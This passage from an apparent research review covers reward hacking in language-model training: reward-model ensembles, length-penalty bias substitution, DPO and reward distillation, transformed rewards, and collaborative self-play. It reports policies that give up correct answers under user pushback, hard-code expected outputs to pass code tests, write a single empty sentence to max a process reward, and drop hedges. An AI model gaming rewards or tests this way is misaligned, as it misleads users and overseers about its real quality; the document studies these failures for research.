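As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, WARM and similar methods vary only the finetuning. Averaging weights generally works only when the models share a pretrained starting point, so WARM can't easily be combined with separate pretraining, which gave the best results in their study. These methods reduce the compute needed to run an ensemble, but there is little reason to expect them to remove errors that remained in an ensemble of five separately pretrained models.

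### Correcting one bias at a time

If every reward model overrates length, a developer could subtract a length penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters and a recent reward model of 8 billion. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting.

The penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Confidence also became less informative, with the chance that the model was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one dropping from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy.

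Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly, so a length penalty pushes the policy towards unhedged claims. Some of the loss in accuracy may come from having fewer words to work out an answer, but that wouldn't explain why confidence rose.

They also proved that tests on a fixed set of responses can't rule out substitution. Their proof compares four cases that differ only in the starting policy, with the same reward model, correction and test set. The test scores are identical in all four, even if the tester knows the true quality of each response in the set. After training, one policy is better with no side effects, another is better but has a new bias, a third has replaced one bias with another without improving, and the fourth is worse. To distinguish them, a developer has to sample from the policies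 trained before and after the correction, and measure other features as well as quality.

Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on reducing such biases reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. Twelve reported better quality in the optimised policy, but without the necessary checks on other features. This matters for the five changes that Eisenstein and colleagues found, because correcting lists, length and copying separately could create a sixth that nobody is measuring.

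### Ensembles and newer rewards in 2026

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared an ensemble that averages independently trained reward models with other defences. They tested sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), length, and code that cheats to pass visible tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The last column shows results for their own method, an "auditor" that reads the reward model's internal activations and lowers the reward for responses that look exploitative.

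| Measure | Before RLHF | Single reward model | Single model with KL penalty | Ensemble | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 | 157 |
| Rate of cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 40.6% | 18.4% |

The ensemble undid about half of the rise in sycophancy and three-fifths of the rise in length, but less than a third of the rise in cheating. It also lowered helpfulness by 12 points, and on sycophancy and cheating it did only slightly better than a KL penalty. Results were similar with two other language models. The auditor's lead may be inflated, because researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The auditor also relied on more than the scores, since the team checked its examples of good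 responses against task-specific measures of the truth, the kind of evidence that Afrin and Shihab's proof requires.

Newer kinds of reward have the same problem. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer, which should make it harder to reward a wrong argument. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy of 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, with only these scores as reward. With one process reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. When the team rephrased the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

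With another process reward model, which looks for the first wrong step, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step and then stop, which avoided mistakes because it included no mathematics. The problems were far too hard for a policy of this size, so it had little chance of raising its reward by solving them, and a stronger policy might have done better.

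The two process reward models failed in different ways, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that combining models with complementary strengths might help. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed. When the flawed answer lacked necessary caveats, a 3-billion-parameter model chose the sound answer only 21% of the time, compared with 77% for a 20-billion-parameter model. On one set of off-topic answers, the smaller model did better, at 93% compared with 68%.

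Liu and colleagues didn't test an ensemble, and they used a fixed set of flawed answers, whereas a policy in training can search for errors that all the models in an ensemble make. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, evaluators from four model families supplied the reward, and the policy appears to have found strategies that worked on all of them.

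## Berant's later work on rewards for language models

After studying how to combine reward models in *Helping or Herding?*, Berant co-wrote papers on how the policy learns from a reward, how much a high score is worth and, most recently, whether the reward has to come from a model of human preferences.

### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Meta adopted for Llama 3, trains the policy on the preference data itself. It relies on the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, rearranged to give the reward for which a given policy would be ideal:

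r(x, y) = λ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The loss for each labelled pair is then

−log σ(λ · log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − λ · log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

In DPO, the policy acts as its own reward model, and a response's implied reward rises as training makes the response more likely. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute because it needs no reinforcement learning and no new responses from the policy.

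The weakness is that this loss keeps falling as the preferred response's lead in implied reward grows, without ever reaching zero. It is 0.049 at a lead of 3 points and 0.0025 at 6 points. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) proved that the optimal lead is infinite if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each response's probability separately. Real training comes fairly close to these conditions, since most pairs have only one label and the policy has billions of parameters. A larger λ slows the growth of the lead but doesn't stop it.

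The policy may not even learn to give the preferred responses, because the loss depends only on how probable the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. If the preferred response's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million while the rejected one's falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the loss still improves. Fisch and colleagues show that a policy can minimise the loss while putting nearly all its probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data. Other researchers had already observed preferred responses becoming less likely during DPO.

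### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues, with Berant as last author, bring the reward model back but keep the simple training. They first train a reward model r on the preference data, then train the policy to minimise

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − λ · log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) + λ · log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x))]²

This squared error is zero when the policy's implied rewards differ by exactly as much as the reward model's scores. If the reward model puts one response 2 points ahead and λ is 0.5, training should multiply that response's probability relative to the other's by about 55. A larger increase raises the loss, so the policy has a finite target. The team calls this distillation, the usual name for training one model to reproduce another's outputs.

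A separate reward model learns from the same labels with the same kind of loss, so its scores could in principle grow without limit too. Fisch and colleagues reply that developers can regularise a separate reward model more easily. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) provide some independent support in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They flipped preference labels at random and trained a DPO policy and a separate reward model from the same starting point. The DPO policy memorised the random labels, while the reward model stayed at chance.

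Distillation does nothing about errors in the reward model itself. Fisch and colleagues proved that if the training pairs cover every possible response, the distilled policy is the same one that RLHF would ideally reach with that reward model. Their pessimistic version therefore uses a family of reward models, r₁ to r_k, and looks for the policy that does best according to whichever of them is least favourable:

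max over π of min over i of { E_π[rᵢ] − E_π₀[rᵢ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) }

The first two terms give the policy's average improvement over the starting policy, as reward model i scores it. Subtracting the starting policy's average removes any constant that one model adds to all its scores. This approach compares average improvements, whereas the minimum rule in *Helping or Herding?* compares scores for single responses.

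To train on this objective, the team uses a theorem that its solution is the policy closest to the starting policy among those that are ideal for some member of the family. In each batch, the policy is trained to match whichever reward model it already fits best, and a penalty discourages it from dropping responses that the starting policy would give. If the family is too small, it may contain no good reward model, and if it is too varied, almost any change will score worse under some member, so the policy will barely move.

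### A test with shifted length preferences

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons, relabelled the data with it and later used it to judge the policies. After relabelling, the longer summary won 61% of the time. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, so most sets were misleading about how much length affects the oracle's scores.

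The pessimistic version used five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. When longer summaries won at most half of the training pairs, every version of distillation significantly outperformed DPO, and the five-model version was generally the best. Distilling a single reward model worked best when longer summaries won more than 60% of the time.

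The ensemble probably helped because its members disagreed about length. When the training data favoured short summaries, the reward model that the policy matched best was often one trained to favour long ones. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run did not help. The researchers knew which feature the data misrepresented and designed the family of reward models around it, but a developer who doesn't know the bias can't do this. Judging results by the oracle also hides any mistakes the oracle makes.

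On ordinary data the gains were small. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged assistant replies, the five-model version beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues later tested the single-model version with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a reward model as the judge. The table shows win rates, averaged over comparisons with the starting policy and with the preferred responses in the data.

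| Share of labels flipped | DPO | Distillation | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 59.6% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 39.9% |

Distillation helps most at 30% noise. At 45%, the labels contain so little information that there is hardly anything to distil from the reward model. The newer method distils the reward model's preference probabilities instead of its scores and can mix in the original labels. After correcting for length, Zhang and colleagues found that distillation did slightly better than DPO with Mistral 7B and slightly worse with Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses.

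### Making high scores worth less

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, kept RLHF and changed the reward that the policy maximises. They replaced the score r with

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Here r_ref(x) is the score of a response that is good enough for that prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference, so u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is "good" in this sense.

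With a reference value of 0, raising a score by 2 points from −1 to 1 adds 1.0 to the transformed reward, while raising it by 2 points from 4 to 6 adds only about 0.016. A response can gain at most log 2, or about 0.69, over one at the reference value. Improving weak responses therefore increases the transformed reward more than pushing strong ones higher, and the reward model is least likely to be reliable at very high scores. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that people would prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With λ = 1, training on raw rewards favours the second response by a factor of 10, while training on transformed rewards favours it by a factor of 1.01.

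In the earlier example, a small bonus raised the share of lists from 8% to about 49%. With transformed rewards, the share would rise to only about 22% if the replies score at the reference value, and would hardly change if they score 4 points above it. But it would still reach about 41% if they score 2 points below it. Wang and colleagues also had to use a smaller λ to move the policy as far as with raw rewards, which restores some of the bonus's effect.

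The reference has to vary by prompt because the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fix the level of the scores. For helpfulness, the team used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used the scores of variations on "I can't answer that". The log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 gave worse results than raw rewards, and subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference.

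In the experiments, a small PaLM 2 policy learned from reward models with 220 million parameters. Transformed rewards gave higher win rates than raw ones at every distance from the starting policy, with both T5-XXL and PaLM 2 as evaluators. With transformed rewards, the policy also used fewer lists and less often told people to see a doctor, lawyer or other professional, advice that the harmlessness reward model scored too highly.

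The transformation never changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, so best-of-n with a single reward model would pick the same response as before. An error that raises a poor response's score to the reference value also still adds almost its full amount to the transformed reward.

### Requiring every property at once

Developers often want a policy to be both helpful and harmless, and they usually add the two scores. A response can then make up for being harmful by being very helpful. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The raw scores of the two responses add up to the same total.

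If the judgements are independent given the prompt and response, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every property, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. This probability is 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second, so with λ = 1 the policy favours the first by a factor of 1.8. Wang and colleagues compared this sum with the best weighted sum of raw scores, counting a win only when a response beat the starting policy's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often under both RLHF and best-of-n. It won more often even close to the starting policy, where there is little reward hacking, so part of the gain probably comes from combining the scores better.

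In *InfAlign*, a related method, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) replace each response's score with the share of the starting policy's responses that it beats. They then adjust this rank to suit how users will sample from the policy, such as by best-of-n. This improved best-of-4 win rates over rival methods by up to 3% on assistant replies and 8% on summaries. They report that the ranking step also reduces reward hacking.

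### Rewarding a group for correct answers

For some tasks, developers can check the answer itself. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step of a maths solution by how much it changes the chance that a separate "prover" policy reaches the right answer. Adding these step rewards to the final-answer check made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6%.

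Berant's two 2025 papers on collaborative self-play use checked answers to train language models to communicate. In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) set up three copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B that share weights. One copy receives a factual question but has no search tool, so it asks the other two. One helper can search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. Each helper decides whether to search, then gives either a confident answer or a hedged one, and the asker picks a final answer. The group shares a reward equal to the accuracy of that answer, minus a small penalty for each search.

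This reward has no explicit term for honesty or confidence. Even before training, when the asker received one confident and one hedged answer, it relayed the confident one 80% of the time, so a helper that is confidently wrong loses points for the group. To avoid learning from lucky guesses, the team sampled 32 conversations per question, found the sequence of actions with the best average reward, and trained the model on the best conversation that followed that sequence. They repeated this process three times.

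A simplified two-helper game in the paper shows when the incentive should work. The helper with the better tool searches, and the other guesses and hedges, if two conditions hold. First, searching must improve the better-equipped helper's accuracy by more than the penalty for searching. Second, either the other helper's search must not be worth that penalty, or the better tool must be better by more than twice the penalty. If both tools are useful and about equally good, the game has two stable outcomes, and a confident answer no longer shows which helper has the better tool.

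The team then tested the trained model alone, with one search tool and nobody to ask. Accuracy in the table is F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. "Prompted" is the same model before training, given instructions and examples.

| Questions | Search tool | Prompted: F1 | Prompted: searches | Self-play: F1 | Self-play: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
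| BioASQ (biomedical) | PubMed | 0.577 | 98.4% | 0.568 | 22.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | Wikipedia | 0.423 | 97.2% | 0.538 | 18.2% |
| PopQA (general) | Wikipedia | 0.338 | 99.5% | 0.321 | 48.0% |
| PopQA (general) | PubMed | 0.112 | 97.7% | 0.235 | 19.1% |
| EntityQuestions (not used in training) | Wikipedia | 0.521 | 99.4% | 0.434 | 36.2% |

Self-play nearly matched the prompted model with far fewer searches when the tool suited the questions, and did much better than the prompted model when the tool suited them poorly. On EntityQuestions, which often asks about obscure subjects, it searched too little and lost accuracy. The model's choice to answer or hedge also predicted much better whether it was right. Training it directly to answer when correct and hedge when wrong gave slightly better calibration still, so self-play's main advantage is that it doesn't need labels for when to answer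 or hedge.

In one variant, the team told the asker which helper had given which answer. The asker could then learn to trust the PubMed helper on medical questions and ignore how confident either helper was. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the hedges became much less informative, which someone watching only the group's reward would barely have noticed. The helpers had hedged reliably only because the group needed them to, and this small change to the prompt removed that need.

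### Asking, guessing or covering several meanings

The second paper, with Berant as first author, deals with ambiguous questions such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. An assistant can guess, answer for both teams or ask which one the user means. Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B in conversations with a simulated user who knew the intended meaning. The reward was

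accuracy − α · (number of clarifying questions) − β · (number of words in the final answer)

Accuracy is again measured by F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant's prompt includes α and β, so one model can learn to behave differently as the costs change. For example, if a clarifying question raises expected accuracy by 10 points, it is worth asking at α = 2 but not at α = 20.

On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, the trained assistant earned an average reward of 6.6, compared with −34.5 for the prompted model, which asked too many questions and gave too many long answers. A model trained only to answer directly is a fairer comparison, and it earned 3.6. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained assistant earned 54.3, and a model that always asked for clarification earned 45.5.

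The trained assistant asked a clarifying question in 55% of conversations when asking carried no penalty (α = 0) and 18% at α = 20, and it adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team only prompted, asked more often as the penalty rose. The newer Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, but its rate fell only from 34% to 22%. The trained assistant adapted less reliably on individual questions. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was the best choice, it switched correctly 45% of the time on general questions and 62% on financial ones. For the choice of whether to cover several meanings, which depends on β, the rates were 9% and 14%.

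Both teams present self-play as a way to teach communication skills. Reading it as an answer to reward hacking is an interpretation, but a reasonable one, because the reward compares the final answer with a known correct one, so the policy has no learned score to exploit. One remaining loophole is that the simulated user could ignore the assistant and answer from its own knowledge, which would earn the assistant credit for a useless reply. Berant and colleagues told it not to, and discarded conversations in which more than half the words of the user's answer did not appear in the assistant's. Self-play in this form also needs questions with known answers. Eisenstein and colleagues hope to extend it to tasks where nothing can check the result, but there the group's reward would probably have to come from a learned model again.
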